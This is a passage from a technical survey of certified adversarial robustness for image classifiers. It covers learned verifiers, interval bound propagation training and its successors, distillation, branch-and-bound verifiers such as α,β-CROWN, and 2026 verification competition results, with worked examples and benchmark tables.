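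PVT does not outperform adversarial training as consistently as they claim. The PVT networks made slightly fewer errors under attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but many more on SVHN. Out of 100 SVHN house numbers, the adversarially trained network read 93 correctly without an attack and 76 under attack, but none were proved robust. The PVT network read 83 correctly without an attack and 67 under attack, and 62 were proved robust. On CIFAR-10, a much larger adversarially trained network had an error of only 12.7% on ordinary images and 54.2% under attack, both far lower than PVT's.

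An error bound of 100% means only that the verifier proved nothing about an adversarially trained network, which may still be robust. But if proofs are the aim, PVT has a clear advantage. Its MNIST network was so easy to verify that 15 milliseconds per image gave bounds close to the error that a strong attack could cause. Dvijotham and colleagues could not get any useful bound for adversarially trained convolutional networks, so they compared PVT with smaller, fully connected adversarially trained networks that had an added penalty on large weights. These had weaker bounds than the PVT network at every time limit they tried.

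On CIFAR-10, the PVT classifier got more than half of the unaltered images wrong, nearly twice as many as the network with ordinary training. Changing κ trades ordinary accuracy against proved robustness. At κ = 1, the best verifier for CIFAR-10 lowered the proved bound to 70.79%, but ordinary error rose to 59.38%. Compared with that setting, the published choice of κ = 0.5 gave at least 2.5 points less proved robustness and 8 points more ordinary accuracy.

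### Was it first on CIFAR-10?

Dvijotham and colleagues presented their networks as the first known to be verifiably robust on CIFAR-10, and their bounds as the first non-trivial ones for that dataset. A classifier that gives the same answer for every image is perfectly robust and has an error of 90% on CIFAR-10, so 73.33% is better than trivial, but not by a wide margin.

PVT's claim to be first is weaker, because the same group had made that claim two months earlier for its bounds on an adversarially trained network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons. PVT could at most be the first method to train a CIFAR-10 network for verification and obtain a useful bound. Even that is doubtful, because Wong and colleagues published CIFAR-10 results in the same month. They proved an error bound of 36.4% at a radius of 2/255 and reported that the previous best at that radius was 80%.

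The two results don't show which method was better, because PVT's radius of 0.03 is nearly four times as large as 2/255, and a larger perturbation set is much harder to cover. On MNIST, where both used a radius of 0.1, Wong and colleagues proved a bound of 3.1%, compared with PVT's 4.44%. But they had worked on scaling their method to larger networks and also combined several networks in cascades, so the difference might come from the size of the models. That July, *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2018) presented another scalable method for certified training. Several groups had evidently arrived at certified training for larger networks at about the same time, but only PVT used a learned verifier.

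### How much the learned verifier added

The comparison of the three verifier designs tests that part directly. All the networks used κ = 1, and each bound comes straight from the multipliers that the network's own verifier supplied. The last column is the difference between the previous two. It gives the share of images that neither the attack nor the proof decided.

| Dataset | Verifier | Ordinary error | Error under attack | Proved bound | Undecided |
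|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Constant (intervals) | 1.29% | 3.08% | 5.00% | 1.92% |
| | Direct | 1.20% | 2.87% | 4.44% | 1.57% |
| | Backward-forward | 1.28% | 3.07% | 4.72% | 1.65% |
| SVHN | Constant (intervals) | 24.80% | 38.03% | 45.92% | 7.89% |
| | Direct | 22.50% | 35.98% | 42.93% | 6.95% |
| | Backward-forward | 16.59% | 33.14% | 41.52% | 8.38% |
| CIFAR-10 | Constant (intervals) | 60.12% | 69.32% | 72.21% | 2.89% |
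| | Direct | 59.38% | 67.68% | 70.79% | 3.11% |
| | Backward-forward | 58.89% | 68.05% | 71.36% | 3.31% |

Learned multipliers gave a lower bound than intervals every time, usually by a small margin. On CIFAR-10 the best learned verifier improved the bound by 1.42 points, or 142 of the 10,000 test images. Each design has only one figure, with no spread over repeated runs, so some of this difference might be due to chance. The more elaborate backward-forward design beat the direct one only on SVHN.

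Learned multipliers left slightly fewer images undecided on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the intervals left the fewest, and on SVHN the verifier with the lowest bound left the most. Tighter proofs should leave fewer images undecided, so most of the gain on CIFAR-10 and SVHN seems to come from the classifiers themselves, which made fewer mistakes under attack. A plausible explanation is that a classifier trained on interval bounds changes until those bounds are fairly tight for it, losing some accuracy in the process, and that a better verifier reduces this loss. On SVHN, ordinary error fell from 24.80% with intervals to 16.59% with the backward-forward verifier, a much larger change than the one in the bound.

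The comparison also mixes two effects, since each design both trained its own classifier and computed the bound for it. Checking all the finished classifiers with one strong verifier would separate the effects, but the paper gives such results only for the winning networks. For SVHN, a fuller verification of the same backward-forward network lowered the bound from 41.52% to 37.56%. This drop is almost as large as the trained verifier's gain over plain intervals, and the bound for the classifier trained on intervals might also have fallen under a fuller check.

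In 2019, the group's paper *A Dual Approach to Verify and Train Deep Networks* called the gap between PVT and interval propagation "surprisingly small" and left open whether training needed tighter bounds. By then the group had obtained better results with carefully tuned interval propagation alone, as described in *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification* (2019).

### What it was for

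The group at DeepMind wanted to apply verification beyond small photographs. In *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) defined a bug as any behaviour inconsistent with a system's specification. They wanted to test for such bugs, train systems to avoid them, and prove their absence. Their examples of specifications included robustness to small changes, safety constraints, and consistency with the laws of physics. Introducing an interview with Kohli, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours wrote that even a small probability of failure would be unacceptable in future autonomous systems, because single mistakes could have very large consequences.

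PVT helps with one obstacle to this plan, which is that it is hard to prove anything about a network that wasn't designed to be provable. It doesn't help specify what the network should do. An issue of the Alignment Newsletter, *Why we should focus on robustness in AI safety*, raised this as an objection to Kohli's programme. Its author guessed that one could write formal safety constraints for traffic lights, whose mistakes can also be extremely harmful. Nobody can yet formally specify what people want from advanced AI, and the author thought this made the problem different in kind from earlier ones. Kohli and colleagues agreed that correct behaviour is often hard to state precisely, and listed learning specifications from human feedback as a research direction.

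They also expected hand-designed verification algorithms to fall behind as AI systems grew more complex. They wrote that if AI could help with evaluation and verification, the process could be "bootstrapped to scale". A learned verifier is a small, early example of this. But the training method they singled out in 2019 was interval bound propagation, which needs no second network.

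## Why training moved to interval bounds, and what it now achieves

Later in 2018, six of PVT's seven authors helped publish a training method that needed no second network. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers on interval bounds alone, and their proofs covered more test images than PVT's on MNIST and CIFAR-10. PVT's constant verifier had already used intervals as a baseline, and Mirman and colleagues had trained on them too. The improvement came from a different loss, a careful schedule and much more computation.

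### The loss and the schedule

Interval propagation ends with a lower and an upper limit for every class score. Gowal and colleagues put these into one list of worst-case scores ŝ, with the lower limit for the correct class and the upper limit for every other class. The loss for an image with label y is

κ · ℓ(s, y) + (1 − κ) · ℓ(ŝ, y)

Here s is the list of scores for the unaltered image, and ℓ is the cross-entropy:

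ℓ(s, y) = log(1 + Σ_{i≠y} e^(s_i − s_y))

In this formula κ weights ordinary accuracy, whereas in PVT it weighted the proof. PVT's proof term, log(1 + e^ζ), treats each wrong class separately. Cross-entropy combines all the wrong classes in one sum, to which the most threatening class contributes most.

Gowal and colleagues also tightened the bounds at the last layer. For example, if the two scores are s_y = a and s_i = a − 1, where a lies between 0 and 2, the correct class y always scores 1 higher. But bounding each score separately allows s_i = 1 together with s_y = 0, so the proof fails. Subtracting the formulas before inserting the limits cancels a and gives s_i − s_y = −1. On MNIST at ε = 0.4, with their smallest network, switching to cross-entropy lowered the proved error by 4.42 percentage points, subtracting first lowered it by 3.88, and the two together lowered it by 5.15. The gains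 were smaller for larger networks.

Like PVT, the method raises ε gradually. Training on CIFAR-10 took 100,000 steps. The first 5,000 were ordinary training, with κ at 1 and ε at 0. Over the next 50,000, κ fell steadily to 0 or ½ while ε rose to its final value. Gowal and colleagues tried both endpoints for κ and kept the better result. They set the final ε 10% above the radius they wanted to verify, because networks trained at a larger radius generalized better.

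Increasing the radius gradually is essential, because at the full radius the bounds on a large untrained network's outputs may be far too wide to guide training. On MNIST at ε = 0.4, no network trained without the gradual increase got above 11.35% accuracy, which is the score for answering "one" every time.

An interval bound takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network, so training is fast. With a small MNIST network on one graphics card, a pass through the training data took 1.5 seconds for ordinary training, 3.5 seconds for interval training, 8.5 seconds for adversarial training and two minutes for Wong and colleagues' method. Gowal and colleagues used the time saved to train larger networks for longer. Their biggest CIFAR-10 network had 17 million weights, and they trained it for 3,200 passes through the data on 32 of Google's machine-learning chips.

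### Better proofs from a weaker bound

The table compares error rates, so lower is better. PVT's radius on CIFAR-10 was 0.03, or 7.65/255, slightly smaller than the interval-trained network's 8/255.

| Dataset and radius | Method | Ordinary error | Error under attack | Proved bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | PVT | 1.20% | 2.87% | 4.44% |
| | IBP | 1.06% | 2.11% | 2.23% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | PVT | 16.59% | 33.14% | 37.56% |
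| | IBP | 14.82% | 32.46% | 37.60% |
| CIFAR-10, about 8/255 | PVT | 51.36% | 67.28% | 73.33% |
| | IBP | 50.51% | 65.23% | 67.96% |

PVT and interval training tie on SVHN, a respectable result for PVT given how small its networks were. Interval training is clearly ahead on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but the comparison doesn't isolate the training method, because Gowal and colleagues used larger networks and checked them with an exact solver, allowing ten minutes per image. Even without the solver, interval bounds gave lower errors than PVT, at 2.92% on MNIST and 68.44% on CIFAR-10. Longer training explains part of the gain, since a run of 350 passes on CIFAR-10 reached only 71.70%, much closer to PVT's 73.33%. Nobody trained PVT at the larger scale, so how much the learned verifier would have added there is unknown.

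Interval training's advantage grew with the perturbation radius. On MNIST at radius 0.3, it lowered the best proved error bound from 19.32% to 8.05%. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, it did worse than Wong and colleagues' method, with a bound of 49.98% against 46.11%.

The speed of interval bounds also made a first attempt at ImageNet possible. Gowal and colleagues shrank the photographs to 64 × 64 pixels, kept all 1,000 classes and trained for a perturbation radius of 1/255. The network classified only 15.96% of the unaltered images correctly, and was provably correct within that radius on 6.13%. Both figures are well above the 0.1% expected from guessing, but too low for practical use.

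### How a network makes loose bounds tight

Interval bounds are too loose to be useful on most ordinary networks. They are still good enough for training because many different sets of weights compute the same function, and the bounds are much tighter for some of those sets than for others.

The example network from the earlier sections was f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) − 1.5, for x between −1 and 1. Its interval bound was 0.5, although its true maximum is −0.5. On the same range of x, a network with a single ReLU gives identical outputs:

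f(x) = −0.5 − ReLU(−x)

Here ReLU(−x) lies between 0 and 1, so intervals place f between −1.5 and −0.5, which is its exact range. This network computes the same function as the first, but it no longer has two neurons whose shared dependence on x the intervals ignore. A loss that contains the interval bound is therefore lower for the second network.

In general, for two consecutive affine layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂ and input half-widths r, interval propagation gives output half-widths of |W₂||W₁|r, while the true ones are |W₂W₁|r. The two are equal when all paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign, so that none cancel. Having few active paths is one way to avoid cancellation, and Gowal and colleagues found that the first-layer filters of their networks were extremely sparse. They concluded that interval training strongly limits what a network of a given size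 can do, which is why larger networks helped.

At large radii, the networks adapted almost completely to interval bounds. The exact solver improved on the interval bound by only half a percentage point for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 0.16 points for MNIST at 0.3. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the verified error was 55.88% with intervals and 49.98% with the solver, so nearly 6% of the images were provably robust but could not be verified with intervals.

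### The paradox of certified training

Training on tighter bounds often doesn't work better than training on loose ones. The dual bound of Wong and colleagues is usually much tighter than intervals on an ordinary network, yet training on it gave a proved error of 78.22% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, about ten points worse than interval training. Jovanović and colleagues studied this in 2022 as "the paradox of certified training". They argue that tightness is only one of the properties a training loss needs, and that the loss should also change smoothly as the weights change. De Palma likewise attributes the success of the loosest relaxations to their smoothness and continuity.

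CROWN, a fast verifier from 2018, shows how a tight bound can fail this test. It places one straight line above the graph of each undecided ReLU and one below, then follows the lines back to the network's input. The lower line is z = αẑ, where ẑ is the ReLU's input and has lower limit l and upper limit u. The usual rule sets α to 1 if u is at least −l, and to 0 otherwise, because this leaves the smaller area between the lines.

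Now shift the second neuron of the example network slightly, so that it computes ReLU(x − s):

| s | Range of x − s | α | CROWN bound on f | Interval bound on f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −1.01 to 0.99 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −0.01 | −0.99 to 1.01 | 1 | −0.51 | 0.50 |

A tiny change in one weight moves the CROWN bound by more than 1 and turns a failed proof into a successful one. The gradient at s = 0.01 gives no sign of this jump, because the bound there doesn't depend on s. The interval bound is useless here, but it never jumps. In a remedy that fits this explanation, Balauca and colleagues (2025) averaged the loss over small random changes to the weights, which smooths out such jumps. They could then train successfully with tighter relaxations.

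An earlier compromise, CROWN-IBP, came from Zhang and colleagues in 2020. It computes the limits of the hidden neurons with intervals and uses CROWN only for the final margins. Training then uses a mixture of two lower bounds on each margin:

m = β · m_CROWN-IBP + (1 − β) · m_IBP

Both bounds are valid, so the mixture is valid too. In the original method, β starts at 1 and falls to 0, so training uses tighter bounds early on, when interval bounds are loosest, and plain interval bounds by the end.

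Recent results suggest that the paradox is less general than its name implies. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, used an automated search to find good settings for several methods. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN-IBP reached 60.94% certified accuracy and plain IBP reached 55.99%. CROWN-IBP was also seven points more accurate on unaltered images. At 8/255, IBP had higher certified accuracy than CROWN-IBP, 35.35% compared with 34.41%. The best final value of β was high at the small radius and close to zero at the large one. Perhaps a small radius leaves fewer ReLUs undecided, so a tight bound jumps in fewer places.

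### What interval-verifiable networks can represent

Smoothness affects which networks training can find, but not whether a good interval-verifiable network exists. Baader, Mirman and Vechev showed in 2019 that for any continuous function on a box and any tolerance δ > 0, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds come within δ of the function's true range on every smaller box inside it. Interval bounds therefore don't limit which continuous functions a verifiable network can approximate, though the network may be enormous.

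A simple case shows where the remaining error comes from. Take three points on a line, at −2, 0 and 2, where the middle one belongs to a different class. The network

g(x) = c − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

equals c − |x|, and it should be positive near 0 and negative near the other two points. With c = 1 it is robust at every radius below 1. No classifier could do better, since at radius 1 the allowed regions touch.

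Interval bounds can't prove this. Within radius r of 0, each ReLU can reach r, but never both at once. Interval bounds assume that both do, so they give a lower bound of c − 2r instead of c − r. Around the point 2, their upper bound of c − (2 − r) is exact. The proofs therefore need 2r < c < 2 − r, which is possible only if r is below ⅔. No choice of c avoids losing a third of the achievable radius.

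By the 2019 theorem, a large enough network can have a provable radius arbitrarily close to 1. But Mirman, Baader and Vechev proved in 2021 that for any network classifying just three points, there is a valid specification about those points that interval analysis cannot prove. They also proved the stronger result that, for any radius, however small, there is a set of points spaced 2 apart that no network with one hidden layer can classify robustly with an interval proof.

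Baader and colleagues showed in 2024 that tighter relaxations can be exact for a wider class of functions of one variable than intervals can. But even the best relaxation that treats each ReLU separately can't be exact for some very simple functions of two variables, such as their maximum. None of these theorems involves training, and it's hard to say how much they matter at the radii used in practice. The drop in ordinary accuracy is at least consistent with a network having to use capacity to avoid cancellation.

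### Mixing attacks with bounds

The true worst-case loss lies between two quantities that are easy to compute:

L_adv ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ L_IBP

L_adv is the loss at the worst point an attack finds, and L_IBP is the loss on the interval scores ŝ. Training on L_adv gives accurate networks that verifiers can't handle, while the networks trained on L_IBP are verifiable but make many mistakes. Most methods since 2020 train on a loss between the two. Unlike L_IBP, such a loss is not a proved bound, so the finished network has to be verified separately.

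COLT, by Balunović and Vechev (2020), does this one layer at a time. It computes a convex set S_k that contains every value layer k can produce for the allowed inputs, and then attacks inside that set:

maximum over v in S_k of ℓ(h_K(…h_{k+1}(v)…), y)

Training adjusts the later layers to resist this attack, freezes the next layer and repeats the procedure from there. The attacker is stronger than a real one, because S_k also contains values that no image produces. A later method, TAPS, splits the network in two, passes intervals through the first part and attacks the second.

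IBP-R, another method from this family, adds a penalty to adversarial training. For each ReLU whose input may be negative or positive, the penalty is proportional to u · |l|, where l and u are the lower and upper bounds on that input. This product is twice the area of the triangle that Wong and Kolter put around the ReLU's graph, so reducing it tightens the relaxation or makes the neuron always on or always off.

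SABR, which Müller and colleagues introduced in 2023, shrinks the region instead. It runs an attack, then passes intervals through a small box around the point found:

centre: x_c = x + clip(x_adv − x, −(1 − λ)ε, (1 − λ)ε)

loss: L_IBP on the box |x′_j − x_c,j| ≤ λε

Clipping moves the small box's centre inward just far enough for the box to fit inside the full one. On the example network, suppose the attack ends at x = 1 and λ is 0.1. The small box runs from 0.8 to 1, and the interval bound on f is 2 − 0.8 − 1.5 = −0.3. The true maximum is −0.5 and the full box gave a bound of 0.5, so the small box removes most of the overestimate. However, the loss ignores everything outside the small box.

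De Palma and colleagues found in 2024 that simply averaging the two ends works as well. MTL-IBP averages the losses:

(1 − α) · L_adv + α · L_IBP

CC-IBP averages the margins before it computes the loss:

ℓ evaluated at the margins (1 − α) · m_adv + α · m_IBP

Suppose there are two classes, the margin under attack is 2, its interval lower bound is −10 and α is 0.1. CC-IBP computes the loss at a margin of 0.8, which is about 0.37. MTL-IBP gives 0.9 × 0.127 + 0.1 × 10, or about 1.11. The CC-IBP loss never exceeds the MTL-IBP loss, because cross-entropy is convex. De Palma and colleagues call a loss of this kind expressive if it changes continuously and monotonically from L_adv at α = 0 to L_IBP at α = 1. The SABR loss is also expressive, with λ in place of α.

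The best value of α can be very small. For CC-IBP on CIFAR-10, De Palma used 0.5 at a radius of 8/255 but only 0.01 at 2/255, which gave the attack 99% of the weight. The remaining 1% may be enough because a network not trained for interval bounds can have very negative interval margins. If the interval margin is −1,000, 1% of it is −10, which outweighs a comfortable margin under attack.

The mixtures helped most at the small radius. In the CIFAR-10 results De Palma collected, switching from plain IBP to CC-IBP at 2/255 raised ordinary accuracy from 68.06% to 79.51% and certified accuracy from 56.18% to 63.50%. At 8/255, the switch raised ordinary accuracy from 48.94% to 54.46%, but certified accuracy only from 34.97% to 35.42%.

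### Learning from a teacher that verifiers cannot handle

Adversarially trained networks are still more accurate than any of these. De Palma uses one as the teacher in knowledge distillation, where a student network learns from the teacher's outputs or internal values as well as from the labels. Here both networks have the same architecture, and the student copies the teacher's features, which are the values just before the last layer.

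Let t_i be the teacher's features for the unaltered image. The student's features should stay close to them for every allowed change to the image. Finding the worst case exactly is too hard, but if intervals place feature i of the student between l_i and u_i, then its squared distance from t_i is largest at one of the two ends. This gives an upper bound on the total:

Σ_i max((l_i − t_i)², (u_i − t_i)²)

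De Palma's method, CC-Dist, first moves both ends towards the student's features at the attack point, using the same α as CC-IBP. It then multiplies the sum by a constant and adds it to the CC-IBP loss. The table compares students with their teachers. Verifying an adversarially trained network takes so long that De Palma computed the certified accuracies on only the first 500 test images.

| Dataset and radius | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Certified, first 500 images |
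|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Teacher | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| | Student | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Teacher | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| | Student | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Teacher | 47.18% | 34.17% | 17.4% |
| | Student | 43.78% | 32.30% | 32.6% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64, 1/255 | Teacher | 40.30% | 25.34% | 0.0% |
| | Student | 28.17% | 17.87% | 5.6% |

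At 2/255, the student loses less than seven points of ordinary accuracy, and the share of images with a proof rises from about one in eighty to nearly two in three. CC-IBP without a teacher does almost as well, so most of that rise comes from the interval term. Averaged over six training runs, distillation raised ordinary accuracy at 2/255 from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. At 8/255, it added a point of ordinary accuracy, and the change in certified accuracy was within the noise. Distilling from a teacher with only ordinary training gave worse results.

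With distillation, the networks averaged 28.62% ordinary accuracy and 14.12% certified accuracy on the shrunken ImageNet photographs, about twice what Gowal and colleagues achieved in 2018. These networks also show that the first 500 images can be an unreliable sample. The student in the table has 5.6% certified accuracy on those images but 13.96% on the whole validation set.

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, copy the teacher's predictions instead of its features. Their loss for AD-CERT is

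(1 − α) · KL(P_teacher(x) ‖ P_student(x_adv)) + α · L_IBP

P stands for the class probabilities that a network assigns, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second set of probabilities is from the first. The student is trained to assign an attacked image the same probabilities that the teacher assigns the clean one, so the target gap between class scores is finite. If the teacher gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 5%, the student's cat score should exceed its dog score by log 18, or about 2.9. Ordinary adversarial training always rewards a larger gap, which may make the network harder to bound.

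AD-CERT certified 65.08% of the CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255, about half a point more than CC-Dist, but its ordinary accuracy was lower. When Melis and colleagues retrained CC-Dist in their own software with their own teacher, its certified accuracy was 59.80%, nearly five points below De Palma's figure. They acknowledge that more tuning of CC-Dist might narrow the gap. Because two versions of CC-Dist can differ this much, AD-CERT's half-point lead is weak evidence that it is the better method for certified accuracy.

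### Where certified accuracy stands

Each cell below gives ordinary accuracy, then certified accuracy. The first four rows come from the search by Kaulen and colleagues, who list two settings for each method. The table shows the setting with the higher certified accuracy.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, retuned | 69.18% / 55.99% | 50.98% / 35.35% | 32.12% / 21.60% |
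| CROWN-IBP, retuned | 76.33% / 60.94% | 52.47% / 34.41% | 30.82% / 22.20% |
| SABR, retuned | 80.15% / 64.44% | 54.93% / 34.96% | 40.61% / 28.86% |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | 79.87% / 64.54% | 54.18% / 35.27% | 39.75% / 30.67% |
| CC-Dist | 81.55% / 64.60% | 55.13% / 35.52% | 43.78% / 27.88% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% / 65.08% | 53.69% / 35.84% | 40.06% / 28.19% |
| SortNet (not a ReLU network) | 67.72% / 56.94% | 54.84% / 40.39% | 25.69% / 18.18% |

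Results have clearly improved at a radius of 2/255 since 2018, when Gowal and colleagues certified about 50% of the images. At 8/255 they certified 32%, and new losses have added less than four points for ReLU networks in the eight years since. Plain IBP with good settings is within half a point of the best of these losses. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large radii has stalled. On MNIST at 0.3, they suspect that interval-based training has reached its limit, because IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP all reach about 94%.

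The exception at 8/255 is SortNet, whose specially designed neurons make it 1-Lipschitz with respect to the largest pixel change. This means that changing every pixel by at most ε changes every score by at most ε. If the correct class leads by more than 2ε, no allowed change can make another class overtake it, so a single ordinary run of the network proves the prediction robust. SortNet's certified accuracy is about four and a half percentage points higher than the best ReLU network's at 8/255, but far lower at the smaller radii. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at large radii. Lipschitz networks and certificates based on random noise do especially well when the perturbation set limits the Euclidean size of the whole change instead of the change to each pixel.

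### How much of the progress is tuning

Certified training has many settings, including schedule length, attack strength and training radius. Papers have mostly reported one hand-picked combination for each method. Kaulen and colleagues ran three automated searches of 100 trials each for every method and benchmark, and kept every result that no other result beat on both ordinary and certified accuracy. The resulting trade-off curves show, for example, that SABR tends to be better when ordinary accuracy has priority, and MTL-IBP when certified accuracy does.

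Tuning often changed the results more than the choice of method did. SABR's certified accuracy on TinyImageNet was 20.96% in an earlier benchmark, and the search raised it to 28.86% while adding ten points of ordinary accuracy. Plain IBP and CROWN-IBP improved when training moved gradually from the ordinary loss to the certified one, as Gowal and colleagues had done with κ. Later papers had dropped that transition as unnecessary.

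A more serious problem is that researchers commonly use the test images to choose their settings. De Palma did so, and Kaulen and colleagues did the same in their main experiments for comparison, while calling it "clearly problematic". If one trains 300 networks and keeps those with the best test scores, some will have been lucky on those images. To measure the effect, Kaulen and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with a fifth of the training images set aside for choosing the settings. The resulting networks were worse on the test set in every comparison at 2/255 and in almost every one at 8/255. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance. Some of the drop might come from having fewer images to train on, but the accuracies in the table above are probably somewhat too high.

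Kaulen and colleagues also object to raising certified accuracy by giving the verifier more time. They would prefer networks that can be verified by a check that takes little computation. On CIFAR-10, they found that a limit of 100 seconds per image led to the same ranking of settings as a limit of 1,000 seconds.

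## Checking a finished network by branch and bound

Most of the certified accuracies in the previous section come from a separate check after training, when a verifier can spend seconds or minutes on each image. The leading verifiers do this by branch and bound, which splits a verification problem into smaller cases until each is proved or refuted. They usually split on a ReLU whose input can be negative or positive. One case assumes the ReLU is on and the other assumes it is off, so the ReLU is linear in each case and needs no approximation.

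A typical check starts with an attack, because a single counterexample disproves the property. If the attack fails, the verifier computes a bound on the worst case, which may be enough to prove the property. The verifier splits the problem into subproblems only if neither step gives an answer.

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry in the 2026 verification competition, stops after the bound without splitting, so comparing it with the winner suggests how much splitting adds. On the main track's 3,373 problems, SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, found 1,182 counterexamples and 1,982 proofs. SuperSimple ran without a graphics card, which probably explains part of the gap. Even so, attacks alone evidently find most violations, while most proofs take more work.

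### Linear bounds with adjustable slopes

The bounds usually come from linear bound propagation, the method behind CROWN. Interval propagation carries numbers forward through the network, whereas CROWN carries a formula backward. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, give the general procedure. Suppose the quantity to be bounded satisfies f ≤ A·z + c, where z is the list of outputs of some layer, and each output z_j lies between two straight lines in its own input. Where A_j is positive, the verifier replaces z_j with its upper line, and where A_j is negative, with its lower line. It substitutes affine layers exactly. At the end only the image x is left:

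f ≤ a·x + c

Over a box with centre x₀ and radius ε, the right-hand side is at most a·x₀ + ε·Σ|a_j| + c.

The example network was f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) − 1.5 for −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, and the property was f ≤ 0. The first ReLU is always on, so it equals x + 1. The second has weight −1 and needs its lower line, αx. This gives

f ≤ (x + 1) − αx − 1.5 = (1 − α)x − 0.5

which is largest at x = 1, where it equals 0.5 − α. At α = 0 this is the interval bound, and at α = 1 it is exact. Because the formula still contains x, the contributions of the two neurons can cancel.

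The original CROWN sets each slope α by a fixed rule. In the previous section, a tiny shift of the second neuron changed the α given by that rule to 0, and the proof failed. A later version, α-CROWN, starts from slopes set this way and improves them by gradient steps. On the shifted network with s = 0.01, the bound is 0.5 − 0.99α, so raising α from 0 to 1 lowers it from 0.50 to −0.49, the true maximum. As with the dual variables, any slopes between 0 and 1 give a valid bound.

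### Splitting, and remembering the split

Optimized slopes already settle the example, but it is small enough to show what splitting does. Here are the upper bounds on f before and after splitting the second ReLU:

| Case | Interval bound | Linear bound |
|---|---|---|
| −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 − α |
| x ≤ 0, second ReLU off | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| x ≥ 0, second ReLU on | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Interval bounds are enough on the left half. On the right half, both ReLUs are linear and x cancels, so the linear bound is exact. The interval bound is still loose there because it combines x + 1 = 2 with x = 0, which can't both hold. An interval verifier could split the right half at x = 0.5, which gives a bound of exactly 0 on each piece and completes the proof.

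Splitting the input range works well when there are few inputs, as in the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which have five. Splitting the range of each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image in half once would produce 2^3072 boxes, so verifiers for vision networks mostly split neurons instead.

This creates a new difficulty, because the statement "this hidden neuron is off" does not translate into a smaller box of images. In the example, suppose the verifier records that the second ReLU is off but still lets x range from −1 to 1. Its bound is then f ≤ x − 0.5, which reaches 0.5 at x = 1, a point this case excludes. The β in α,β-CROWN repairs this with a Lagrange multiplier. Since x ≤ 0 in this case, −βx is never negative for β ≥ 0, and adding it keeps the upper bound valid:

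f ≤ (1 − β)x − 0.5

At β = 1 the bound is −0.5 over the whole range. In a large network each split neuron gets its own β, which the verifier optimizes together with the slopes. A graphics card can do this for many cases at once, without solving a separate linear program for each.

The procedure keeps a pool of open cases. It takes one out, picks a neuron, splits the case in two on that neuron, and computes a bound for each half. A half is finished if its bound proves the property; otherwise it goes back into the pool. The procedure ends when the pool is empty or time runs out. Once every undecided ReLU in a case has been split, the case is a linear problem with an exact answer, so the method is complete in principle for ReLU networks.

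Splitting also overcomes the limit on relaxations of single neurons. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1, the triangle relaxation cannot prove an upper bound below 3, although the true maximum is 2. After splitting both neurons, the sum is 2x₁, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ or 0, depending on the case, and none of these exceeds 2. However, the verifier must now check four cases instead of one, and the number can double with every further split. Verifiers therefore choose splits by estimating how much each would improve the bound, and researchers have also tried to train models to make this choice.

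For smooth activations and for the multiplications inside a transformer, splitting narrows the range but never makes the function exactly linear, and the choice of splitting point also matters. Shi and colleagues compute good splitting points in advance by minimizing the area between the upper and lower bounding lines on the two sides, and store them in a table. On a network with sine activations, their method raised the share of verified problems from 4% to 60%.

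### Cutting planes

A finished case can also help with the cases that remain open. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, give each undecided ReLU an indicator z, which is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. Suppose the verifier has proved the case in which neurons 1 and 3 are both off. Any violation must then have at least one of them on:

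z₁ + z₃ ≥ 1

This is a cutting plane, an extra inequality that rules out some solutions of the relaxed problem without ruling out any possible violation. The relaxation allows fractional indicators, so without the inequality a solution might have z₁ = z₃ = 0.4. The inequality also holds in every other branch of the search, even where neither neuron has been split.

A cut with fewer neurons rules out more cases, so the method drops neurons from a proved case and checks whether the proof still holds. An earlier verifier, GCP-CROWN, took its cuts from a general-purpose integer programming solver, which may not return any before the time limit on large networks.

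### The 2026 competition

Since 2020, the annual VNN-COMP has compared verifiers on hardware of equal cost. Right answers earn 10 points each and wrong ones cost 150, with no bonus for speed. The organizers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, which makes 2,400 the highest possible total for the 24 benchmarks of the 2026 main track. These are the results that Ladner and colleagues report:

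| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
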